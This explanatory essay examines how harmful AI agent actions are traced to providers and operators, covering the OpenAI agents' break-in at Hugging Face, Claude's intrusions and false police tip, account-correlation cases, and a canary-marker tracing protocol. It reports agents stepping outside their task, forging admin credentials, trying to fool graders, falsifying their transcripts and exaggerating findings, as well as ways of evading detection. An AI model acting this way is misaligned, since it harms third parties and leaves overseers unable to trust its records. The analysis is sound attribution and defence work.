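On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left in the Organization 1 account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. This answer led OpenAI to realise that the two incidents were the same, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI.

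Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package service and the same Organization 1 account.

| Trace | How it arose | Could an identity scheme have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials known to both companies | The agents collected them and stored copies | No, because they were the victim's secrets |
| The hostname of OpenAI's package service | The agents used the service to reach the internet | Yes, a signed request could name OpenAI in a form that Hugging Face could check |
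| The Organization 1 account | The agents stored files there | Not this account, but a lasting agent ID could also have linked the two sets of activity |

All three traces were accidental, and they are stronger evidence together than separately. OpenAI wrote only that the shared credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Some caution was sensible because the agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where other people could have found them too. The Organization 1 credentials had also leaked publicly, so several unrelated intruders could have used that account.

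The hostname was the only trace that pointed directly to OpenAI, but it didn't show OpenAI's role. An attacker's log contains the names of targets as well as sources, and on 17 July OpenAI had written as a possible victim. Anyone can also type another company's hostname into a command. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first saw the name or whether anybody there recognised it. However, two unrelated attackers are unlikely to have left all three traces, and the companies could then compare their records in detail.

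The match also depended on OpenAI trying to help. If its staff had deleted the credentials without telling anyone, Hugging Face would have had the hostname but not the evidence that matched it. Researchers have since proposed a way for providers and victims to make such comparisons deliberately.

It also helped that the agents weren't trying to hide from Hugging Face's investigators. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to mislead the software that graded their tests, but found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A criminal would have had more reason to use a new storage account for each victim and to keep telltale hostnames out of the traffic.

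### Would signed requests have helped?

Suppose OpenAI had signed its agents' web requests with Web Bot Auth. The result would have depended on where the signing took place.

OpenAI's research environment had a gateway that gave some agents web access under central controls. One purpose of the network controls was to make a model's network activity attributable. The gateway would have been a natural place to sign requests because the agents wouldn't have needed to hold the key. But in July the agents reached the internet through the package service instead, so their requests would still have been unsigned.

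OpenAI could instead have given each agent a key to sign its requests with, but an agent that was already breaking the rules could have left its requests unsigned. Even a cooperative agent's signature might not have reached Hugging Face, because a signature is valid only for the site the request is addressed to. If an agent signs a request to a machine at Modal, and that machine sends a new request to Hugging Face, the new request doesn't carry a valid signature from the agent.

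Hugging Face couldn't have blocked all unsigned requests either. Developers constantly use scripts to download models from it, and few of those scripts sign their requests. Much of this traffic also goes through APIs, which the standard isn't meant to cover.

Keys inside the test environment would also have been at risk. On 13 July agents stole the key that the package service used to sign its access tokens and used it to forge administrator credentials, which the service accepted. If they had stolen a Web Bot Auth key and used it, the signatures would at least have led to OpenAI. But the agents could have left the key on an outside machine for someone else to use.

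Signing might have helped earlier, however. On 26 May, agents in a separate research run used the approved gateway to reach Hugging Face. They found six users' publicly exposed credentials, used them to create a repository, and set up a small program on Hugging Face that relayed their web traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. But if the gateway had signed those requests and Hugging Face had checked the signatures, Hugging Face could have seen OpenAI's software acting through unrelated people's accounts and asked OpenAI about it six weeks before the break-in.

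### One company in every role

OpenAI built and hosted the models involved in the July intrusion, ran the agents and set their tasks, so finding the provider also identified the operator. There was no customer behind the intrusion, unlike the traffic that Browserbase signs.

OpenAI says that most of the activity came from an internal research model that only a few of its staff used, so recognising that model would have told Hugging Face whom to contact. But outsiders had no samples of it to compare with the attack, which made it harder to recognise than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was also available to customers, so recognising it would have left a very large number of possible operators.

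Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents joined the attack. These were among about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised message board. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

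The agents had chosen their own names. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. A later agent with the same task picked a similar but longer name so that others could tell them apart, and went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. These names were useful on the message board, but nothing stopped two agents from choosing the same one. Hugging Face could find out whom to hold responsible without knowing which of the 700 agents had run a particular command, but OpenAI needed to know that to work out why some agents joined in.

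The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' goal. Hugging Face reasonably concluded from its evidence that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, since the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to such tests. OpenAI gives much the same explanation in its report. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

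OpenAI had authorised the test, but nobody had authorised the break-in. Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity. A prosecutor would know which company to charge but would still have to prove intent, and OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Claude had been told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic started its search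 on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two that it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

An outside investigator would have had trouble tracing these cases to Anthropic. In one, Claude registered a free email address and used it to open an account on a public software registry. The registry's security systems removed the harmful package that Claude uploaded, but the account details didn't belong to any person. The test environment also involved an outside company, Irregular, so a trail might have led there before it led to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later made a much larger search and counted four cases, all in tests built by the same partner.

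### The false tip in Philadelphia

Another incident happened on 18 July, two days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in and submitted the tip form.

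In the tip, Claude claimed that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area". According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude left the name and contact fields blank. A nervous human witness might have sent the same tip. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so the police didn't know about it.

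While reviewing how Claude had behaved in tests and internal use, Anthropic found that it had sent a homicide tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip. The police searched the site's records and found the tip only after Anthropic told them. Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of unintended behaviour, including the submission of a sensitive form, without naming the organisations affected.

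The delay did little damage because the site had filtered out the tip. A detective who received it could have wasted time for nearly three months on a witness who didn't exist. The detective might have asked the site for the sender's IP address, but would have had no particular reason to suspect an AI company. Even knowing the model's name would not have identified the sender, because Anthropic sells access to Haiku 4.5 and any customer's agent could have sent the same text.

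A signature would have been more useful here than at Hugging Face. Claude was using the public web as part of its assigned task, so Anthropic could have signed its requests. The site could then have refused signed submissions from automated software, or kept them separate and asked Anthropic about them. The police would still have needed Anthropic to tell them that the tip came from a test and not a customer, unless the company used a separate address for its tests.

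### Who held the decisive records

A week after the intrusion ended, the two companies compared Hugging Face's records of what the intruder had taken with OpenAI's records of what its agents had stored. Neither company could have connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents as quickly from its own records alone.

In Philadelphia, Anthropic held nearly all the relevant evidence. Its records showed which model had sent the tip, on what date and as part of what task. The police had only an anonymous entry among the site's spam, which could confirm Anthropic's account but couldn't have led anyone to Anthropic. The harm was also too small to prompt an investigation. Hugging Face had to explain damaged systems and stolen credentials, while the police had never seen the message and so had no reason to look for its author.

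The people affected therefore depend on developers to search their own records and report what they find. Developers may be reluctant to do so, and outsiders can't easily tell how complete a search was. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues examine its transcripts, but it could redact non-public information from what they published. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and their data omitted a small part of the relevant activity.

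Even a developer's complete records may contain false entries. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. A victim's logs are valuable partly because they provide a separate check on the developer's records. Hugging Face could compare the agents' commands with what had happened on its own servers.

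The police could make a much simpler check because the tip site had kept its spam. If the site had deleted spam after 60 days, Anthropic's records might have been the only evidence left by October that Claude had sent a tip.

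## How AI companies link accounts to one campaign

OpenAI and Anthropic could eventually trace the agents in those incidents because the agents were their own. When a customer misuses a model, the provider has the text of the calls and the account that made them. But the account holder may have lied about their identity and opened hundreds of other accounts. The provider's investigators therefore look for correlations between accounts, as the hotel did when it noticed forty bookings with the same odd spacing in the telephone number, but with far more data.

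### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' systems. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

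The account activity was good evidence that software was doing most of the work. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which nobody could do by hand. The group also sent in far more data than it got back as text, so Claude was probably sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

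None of this showed who those people were. They had falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. The deception worked for a while, partly because they had split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate alone, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. It stated this as fact in its full report and with "high confidence" in its shorter announcement. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) called it a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign.

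The 2025 report doesn't explain how Anthropic linked the accounts to China, or how it then linked them to the Chinese government. It describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and mentions signs that the group handed its access to other teams. This would fit either a state agency or a contractor. Anthropic has since discounted part of this kind of evidence, writing in 2026 that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI lets one person do what used to take a skilled team.

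Security researchers complained that outsiders couldn't check the claims. The report contains no internet addresses, domain names or malware samples from the campaign, so a company that feared it was among the thirty targets couldn't use it to search its own logs for the attackers. Anthropic had notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, so some people had more information than the report contains. There is also a reasonable case for secrecy, because a group that learns how it was recognised knows what to change.

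The 2026 report partly addresses the criticism by including indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that defenders can look for in their own systems. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely applauded the report and that OpenAI's similar reporting lacks such indicators. A victim can use a server address to check whether the same attackers reached its network, but it can't check a conclusion about who they were if that conclusion depends on account records only Anthropic holds.

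### Same campaign, same operator, named operator

Investigators can conclude that several accounts took part in one campaign, that one operator controlled them, or that the operator was a particular person or organisation. Each conclusion requires different evidence, but news reports often treat them as the same.

A campaign can have more than one operator. Anthropic disrupted several clusters of accounts belonging to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. The affiliates seemed to have their own tools and ways of working. Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they were part of one operation, but this doesn't show that any one of them directed the others.

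In Bangladesh, evidence pointed to one person in Gaibandha District who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. The person used a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic doesn't name the person. The stories favoured the Awami League, a political party, but Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for them.

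To name an operator, investigators need evidence connecting the accounts to a real person or organization, and operators often provide it themselves. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs, which hide a user's network address, and registered with foreign telephone numbers. But they told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, and had it prepare documents with their institutions' branding in the footer. Anthropic confirmed some staff members' roles from public sources.

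Even a named operator may be working for somebody else. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to one Claude account through their shared hosting, and the account to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Anthropic couldn't establish which customers had paid for the articles.

Confidence can also differ between conclusions about the same case. Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts monitoring Chinese dissidents belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a government contractor rather than a state body. In the 2025 espionage case, the published evidence for a coordinated campaign is likewise much stronger than the published evidence for a link to the Chinese state.

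### The accounts that copied Claude

The largest published examples of account correlation involve distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had publicly responded when TechInformed covered the accusation.

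These were networks of accounts, not agents acting on third parties such as websites, and Anthropic alleges harm mainly to itself and to national security. But as in the espionage case, the investigators had to work out which accounts belonged together and who was behind them.

A single request usually did not reveal a campaign. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which any business might send. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

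The clues differed between the three companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times, as if one system were spreading its work among them. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its accounts harder to group, but Anthropic matched metadata in the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

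Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors. It doesn't explain what was in the "request metadata" that led it to individual researchers at DeepSeek. An outsider can follow the argument that the accounts were coordinated, but has to trust Anthropic about who operated them.

Each kind of record can link accounts in a different way, and each can mislead:

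| Record | What a match can link | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Accounts that the same person or business pays for | A reseller pays for many customers, or a thief uses someone's card |
| Network address | Accounts used from the same office, server or proxy | A VPN or university puts many people behind one address |
| Timing | Accounts that one program controls | Office hours, or a new model that everybody tries at once |
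| Shared infrastructure, such as servers and domains | Accounts that build or run the same system | Unrelated customers rent from the same hosting company |
| Prompts and files | Accounts that use the same instructions, templates or stolen data | Popular software sends the same prompt for every user |

Payment records often come closest to showing a legal name, while prompts can be the most distinctive evidence. Two accounts that send the same long instructions with the same three spelling mistakes probably have a common source. Matching prompts are weaker evidence when they are the standard instructions of a public hacking tool, because unrelated operators may use the same tool. Several of the operations in Anthropic's 2026 report used PentAGI, which anyone can download, or similar frameworks.

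### How many matches are chance

Suppose a provider is investigating a campaign and has 1,000,000 other accounts that are unrelated to it. The campaign's accounts have two features in common. One is a range of network addresses, which 0.1% of the unrelated accounts also use. The other is an unusual combination of sign-up details, which 1% of them have. If the two features are independent, meaning that having one makes an account no more likely to have the other, the number of unrelated accounts with both is:

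1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10

The reliability of a match depends on the size of the campaign, even when an unrelated account has only a one in 100,000 chance of matching on both features. At that rate, a search of a million accounts would be expected to return ten unrelated ones. If the campaign has 40 accounts and all of them match, the investigator finds 50 accounts, and 80% of them belong to the campaign. If it has two, the investigator finds 12, and ten of those belong to innocent customers. A third independent feature, found in 2% of unrelated accounts, would reduce the expected number of chance matches from ten to 0.2.

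Requiring more features also misses more of the campaign's accounts, because operators vary them to avoid this kind of search. Suppose each of the first two features appears in only 70% of the campaign's 40 accounts, again independently. Requiring both would find about 20 of those accounts. Accepting either one would find about 36, but would also bring in 10,990 unrelated accounts. The looser search might help in deciding which accounts to examine, but it would be a very poor basis for banning any of them.

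Shared traits are also weaker evidence when investigators choose them after comparing the accounts. Suppose an investigator compares two suspicious accounts on 500 traits, each of which appears in 10% of all accounts. Even if the accounts are unrelated, they will share about five of those traits by chance, and an investigator who picks out the five afterwards can make them look like a signature. A fairer test is to choose the traits first and then check whether they also identify campaign accounts that weren't used to choose them.

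Providers rarely publish the numbers outsiders would need to do these calculations. Anthropic describes its confidence as high, medium or low, but doesn't say how often its high-confidence links are wrong.

### Shared proxies and stolen keys

The estimate of ten chance matches holds only if the two features are independent. Suppose the network addresses belong to a proxy service, which relays its customers' traffic so that it seems to come from elsewhere. Of the 1,000 unrelated accounts that use the service, 600 belong to a reseller that opened them all with the same kind of sign-up details. Those 600 match on both features, as do about four of the other 400. The investigator now has 604 false matches instead of ten, and the campaign's 40 accounts are 6% of all matching accounts.

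The match still correctly links those 600 accounts to the one reseller who opened them, but it would be wrong to conclude that one customer was using them all.

Anthropic found a single proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In its September report, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a much larger distillation campaign, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of the accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who relied on shared accounts alone might have attributed all three companies' traffic to one.

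Several customers may share a single account. Anthropic investigated one account that a reseller used to relay messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for virus research. The account's payment and login records could lead to the reseller, but only the prompts could distinguish this customer from the others.

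Prompts can also identify someone who never chose to use the model. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Some requests contained passwords and internal company code. An investigator could have identified some of the customers by reading the requests, but Moonshot was the one evading Anthropic's restrictions.

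Stolen API keys are worse, because the account records lead to a victim. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Banning those accounts would punish the keys' owners. But the prompts may reveal the theft. If an attack stops under one account and continues under another with the same instructions and targets, the provider has good reason to link the two and ask the second account's owner whether their key was stolen.

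### The Mexican intrusions and two providers

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into Mexican government bodies. The Israeli security start-up Gambit Security discovered the campaign. According to Claims Journal (2026), Gambit was looking through public traces of recent attacks when it found long conversations with Claude about the intrusions.

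The attackers divided the work between Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government ... records* reports that Claude generated and carried out about 75% of the remote hacking activity. GPT-4.1 helped analyze the stolen data. A 17,550-line program passed it data from 305 internal servers and produced 2,597 reports, which the attackers then gave to Claude.

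Anthropic's logs would therefore have contained most of the intrusion, along with reports from elsewhere. OpenAI's logs would have contained many requests to analyse server data, which can look like routine system administration. Anthropic had acknowledged the same limitation in its report on the 2025 espionage campaign, writing that "we only have visibility into Claude usage".

The reports could have connected the two halves of the campaign. Text produced by OpenAI's model would have reappeared in prompts to Claude, and hundreds of long matching passages would be much stronger evidence than a shared network address. But neither company would look for matches without a reason to suspect a link, and routinely comparing all their customers' conversations would seriously invade privacy. Here, Gambit gave them a reason when it contacted them.

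Both companies said they had banned the accounts involved. OpenAI added that its tools had refused the attempts it had identified to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with 2,597 finished reports, unless OpenAI meant only the requests it had recognised as harmful.

The evidence for one campaign is strong, because the conversations and the program show how the attackers passed work between the models. The number of people involved is less clear. Claims Journal and *Who Owns This Agent?* describe one person, but Live Science reports a small group. Nobody has publicly named any of them. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Dragos, a security company that Gambit asked to examine the attack on Monterrey's water utility, found no connection to a known state or criminal group. The main clue to the attackers' background was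 consistent use of Spanish, which hundreds of millions of people speak.

Some of the reported victims dispute that they were breached. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, the state of Jalisco denied a breach, and SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. Gambit had an interest in publicity, since it announced $61 million in funding on the same day. It probably didn't invent the campaign, because both providers found accounts to ban and Dragos examined one of the intrusions. It is harder for the providers to confirm how much was stolen. In the 2025 campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have working credentials when it didn't, so its summary of what it stole is weak evidence without the victim's records.

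### What providers share

Providers pass information to each other. According to Anthropic's September report, a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its own platform led Anthropic to an account that was producing Kenyan political posts in batches of fifty. Anthropic also investigated a Chinese studio whose dating apps used Claude to play thousands of fictional people, another provider's model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and a third model to make the pictures. Anthropic gave the relevant details to the other providers and told Apple and Google how the apps had avoided detection in their stores.

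AI companies also share some of this material with governments. Anthropic told government authorities about an Iran-linked user who was compiling information for targeting US naval forces. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

When two providers name the same actor, their agreement is more convincing if they reached that conclusion separately. If OpenAI names a suspect and Anthropic then finds similar accounts, the accounts are new evidence, but the name may still depend entirely on OpenAI's original judgement. The public usually can't tell whether the providers reached their conclusions separately, because the reports often say only that a company shared information "where appropriate".

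It is also hard to tell how much misuse the published cases represent. Martin notes that Anthropic's September report gives no overall figures. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it banned for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of operators could be lower or higher, since the person in Bangladesh had 29 accounts and the reseller's single account served more than a dozen customers.

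Sharing information doesn't keep a determined operator away for long. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. It also worked with partners to shut down the relays and informed other AI companies and governments. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered under new identities.

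Anthropic can now require users of suspicious accounts to verify their identities, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes new accounts harder to open and may give investigators a name, but criminals already have ways around identity checks at other companies. One Russian-speaking group in the September report sent people to fake verification pages, waited while they verified their identities with a real service, and then took over the verified session. The service's records would identify a real person who had passed every check but had no part in what the account did next.

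## Tracing an agent through its model provider's logs

Account records are useful only once somebody knows which account to check, and the person an agent has harmed usually can't identify it. The victim sees what the agent did and the model provider sees the account, but neither can match the two alone. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a few traces happened to appear in both companies' records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron et al., 2026) proposes creating such a trace deliberately.

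An agent has to read to act. If an investigator can put a recognisable piece of text in front of it, and the agent's software passes that text to a hosted model, the text will appear in the provider's logs under a particular account. Chocron and colleagues call this marker a canary. The agent doesn't need an ID, a key or a registration, so the method could work on operators who would never sign up for an identity scheme.

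### From a message to an account

Suppose a fraudster sets up an agent to write to hotel guests. It tells Ana that the hotel in Lisbon couldn't charge her card and asks for the number again. She reports this, and a police investigator takes over the conversation in her name. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The investigator picks some markers at random, keeps the choice secret, and works them into a reply. One might be an invented bank reference, QT-58213-LR.
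2. The investigator notes that the agent received the reply at 14:03. Each participating provider gets the list of markers and a time window, say 13:58 to 14:08, which allows for queues and for clocks that disagree.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and counts how many of the markers each one contains. The investigator doesn't see any of these sessions.
4. The provider ranks the sessions that contain enough markers. It can then warn, slow down or suspend an account itself, or pass the result on for further investigation or legal action.

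The narrow window keeps the search manageable because the work depends on how many sessions were running at about 14:03, not on the size of the whole log. It also excludes nearly all of the provider's other customers.

The fraudster's agent is easy to reach because it answers messages. Other agents only visit things, so the investigator has to guess where they will go next. If an agent is working through a company's staff list, the investigator might put markers on the next employee's page and set the page to send an alert when something opens it. The alert gives the time to search for in the provider's logs, but the agent won't trigger it if the investigator guessed wrong.

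### Exact strings and habits of style

A *lexical* marker is an exact string, such as a file name, a case number or a long random identifier. The provider finds it with an ordinary text search. Two unrelated sessions are extremely unlikely to contain the same long random identifier. In Chocron and colleagues' tests, the search found every such string that reached the model.

Some strings never reach the agent's model, even if the operator isn't hiding anything. Speech recognition may mishear a reference number, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it to the model. When a second AI model extracted the content of web pages, the eight visible markers that got through most often still each reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time.

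An investigator can sometimes use a passage the agent has already read instead of planting one, provided it is long enough and appears in no other session in the window. The MJ Rathbun agent presumably read what Scott Shambaugh wrote when he closed its proposal, so a provider could have searched sessions from the next several hours for his words. But Shambaugh would have needed to ask several providers, because the operator switched between models, and the search might also have matched other people's agents that had read the same public page.

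Police have already used a similar lookup. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a child-exploitation investigation in which a website's administrator told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT and the answers he got. The government quoted these in a search warrant application and asked OpenAI for information about the account behind them, including names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI apparently sent a spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely in this case, because the account's history had to include one specific prompt and two long, specific responses.

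A *semantic* marker is a property of meaning, style or structure. In a conversation, it might be a habit of giving exact figures where rough ones would do, or carrying one analogy through a whole explanation. On a web page, it might be a resemblance to a hobbyist's site. The provider can't search for these properties as strings, so it trains a classifier to judge whether each one is present. Rewording a message often leaves its style recognisable, so Chocron and colleagues rely on semantic markers when the operator may be trying to avoid detection.

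Many innocent people also like exact figures, so one semantic marker proves very little. The investigator therefore draws a secret set of *k* markers from a longer list, and the provider reports only sessions in which it finds at least *m* of them. Chocron and colleagues used a list of 30 markers for conversations, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five.

To see how the rule works, suppose that each property occurs in 10% of ordinary conversations, that the provider recognises a planted one 90% of the time, and that the properties are independent of each other:

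| Markers required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

A provider that requires three of five markers flags fewer innocent customers and misses fewer of the sessions it is looking for than one that relies on a single marker. If it requires more than three, each extra marker protects more innocent customers but makes the provider miss more of those sessions. In practice the markers are not independent, since somebody who cites named authorities probably also gives exact figures. Chocron and colleagues therefore measured the error rates directly.

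### The three tests

For the communication test, a small language model wrote 200,000 conversations of twelve turns each, covering 41 kinds of everyday request. Another AI step rewrote one of the person's turns for each marker. The detector used activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The test measured false matches on about 180,000 unmarked conversations.

The web test imitated an agent that collects information from websites. Chocron and colleagues put markers into pages from a set of 10,000 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used roughly 200,000 other pages to measure false matches. They used a small text classifier to look for the 28 properties on the list.

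In the cyber test, an agent tried to solve fifteen security exercises that each required finding a hidden string on a practice website. The markers were in the sites' pages, and each attempt counted as one session. The false-match rate comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so one more false match would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

The table below shows the results with five markers planted. The last two columns show how many marked sessions the provider still found when the operator's software rewrote the incoming content, first without the list of possible markers and then with it.

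| Test | Markers required | Found | False matches | Found after rewriting, list unknown | Found after rewriting, list known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Communication | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Cyber | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The 19.2% is a serious weakness, because scams and harassment happen through conversation. Using more markers helps. When a conversation contained nine, an operator who knew the list reduced detection only from 100% to 84.7%. The rewriting also removed 28% of names and other named entities and 27% of numbers, details a fraudster's agent might need.

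Chocron and colleagues argue that this damage is a serious drawback of evasion. In separate runs of the cyber test with seven markers, the agent solved 31% of the exercises when nobody rewrote the pages and 9% when an operator who knew the list rewrote them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the success rate also varied widely without rewriting, from 46% on unmarked pages to 50% with three markers and 21% with five.

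The detector would probably do worse outside the laboratory, for several reasons. The marked examples in the web and cyber tests were longer than the unmarked ones, so the detector may have done well partly because it had more text to work with. The researchers chose its sensitivity for the cyber test after seeing how different settings performed. They also didn't test it on any real provider's logs. Real customers upload long contracts and run coding agents for hours, and a long, varied session is more likely to contain four out of five properties by accident.

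### A list of 150 innocent customers

Suppose 10,000 sessions were active at the provider between 13:58 and 14:08. With the communication test's false-match rate, the expected number of unrelated sessions on the list is:

10,000 × 0.015 = 150

The fraudster's session has a 96.4% chance of being among the candidates, but it would be one of about 151. The web test's rate would produce 1,060 wrong candidates, and the cyber test's rate would produce 360. The investigator may also not know which provider the fraudster uses and have to send the request to several. Five providers with 10,000 sessions each would return about 750 wrong candidates in total.

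Chocron and colleagues also report a stricter setting for conversations, which plants nine markers and requires six for a match. Its false-match rate is 0.20%, or about 20 wrong candidates in 10,000 sessions, but it finds only 79.0% of marked conversations. In the other 21% of cases, the provider would still have a ranked list, but everyone on it would be innocent, so a high rank alone isn't enough to act on.

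The most useful next check is probably to compare the fraudulent messages the victim received, which the investigator has, with the provider's record of its model's output in each of the 151 sessions. Software can search for matching sentences, so nobody has to read 150 strangers' conversations. If the agent's messages differ from the model's output, staff can check over a longer exchange whether a model call followed each of the investigator's replies.

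For a scam, the provider could search for the fraudulent message instead of using markers. That works less well for an agent that scrapes pages or breaks into servers, because a web request or a short command may contain nothing distinctive.

The investigator can also repeat the test with a new secret set of markers. If all 150 innocent customers were active again and the errors were independent, about two of them would match a second time, and the fraudster would have a 93% chance of being on both lists. The errors won't be fully independent, though, because a customer who writes in a peculiar style will probably do so in both tests.

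Even an exact match on QT-58213-LR needs this kind of review. It shows that a session received the text, but not that the messages to Ana came from that session. She might have forwarded the exchange to her brother, who pasted it into a chatbot to ask whether it was a scam, in which case his session would contain the reference number too.

Chocron and colleagues would restrict requests to authorised parties, log them so that others can audit them, and require a review through the provider's abuse team or a legal process before anyone acts. They also want the threshold to depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A provider might reasonably ask its abuse team to review an account on a marker match alone, but it should have independent confirmation from the output or the timing before it suspends a business's account or gives a customer's name to the police.

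### Whether police can ask for such a search

In the United States, police probably need a warrant to get the contents of a customer's session. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and responses count as the contents of electronic communications under the Stored Communications Act. The government seems to have accepted this when it sought the ChatGPT warrant.

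OpenAI (2026) has a similar policy for US requests. It discloses content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while a subpoena can be enough for other account information. A request must also "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The ChatGPT warrant could do this by quoting the conversation, and a random reference number might also be enough, but a set of writing habits that matches 151 accounts is not.

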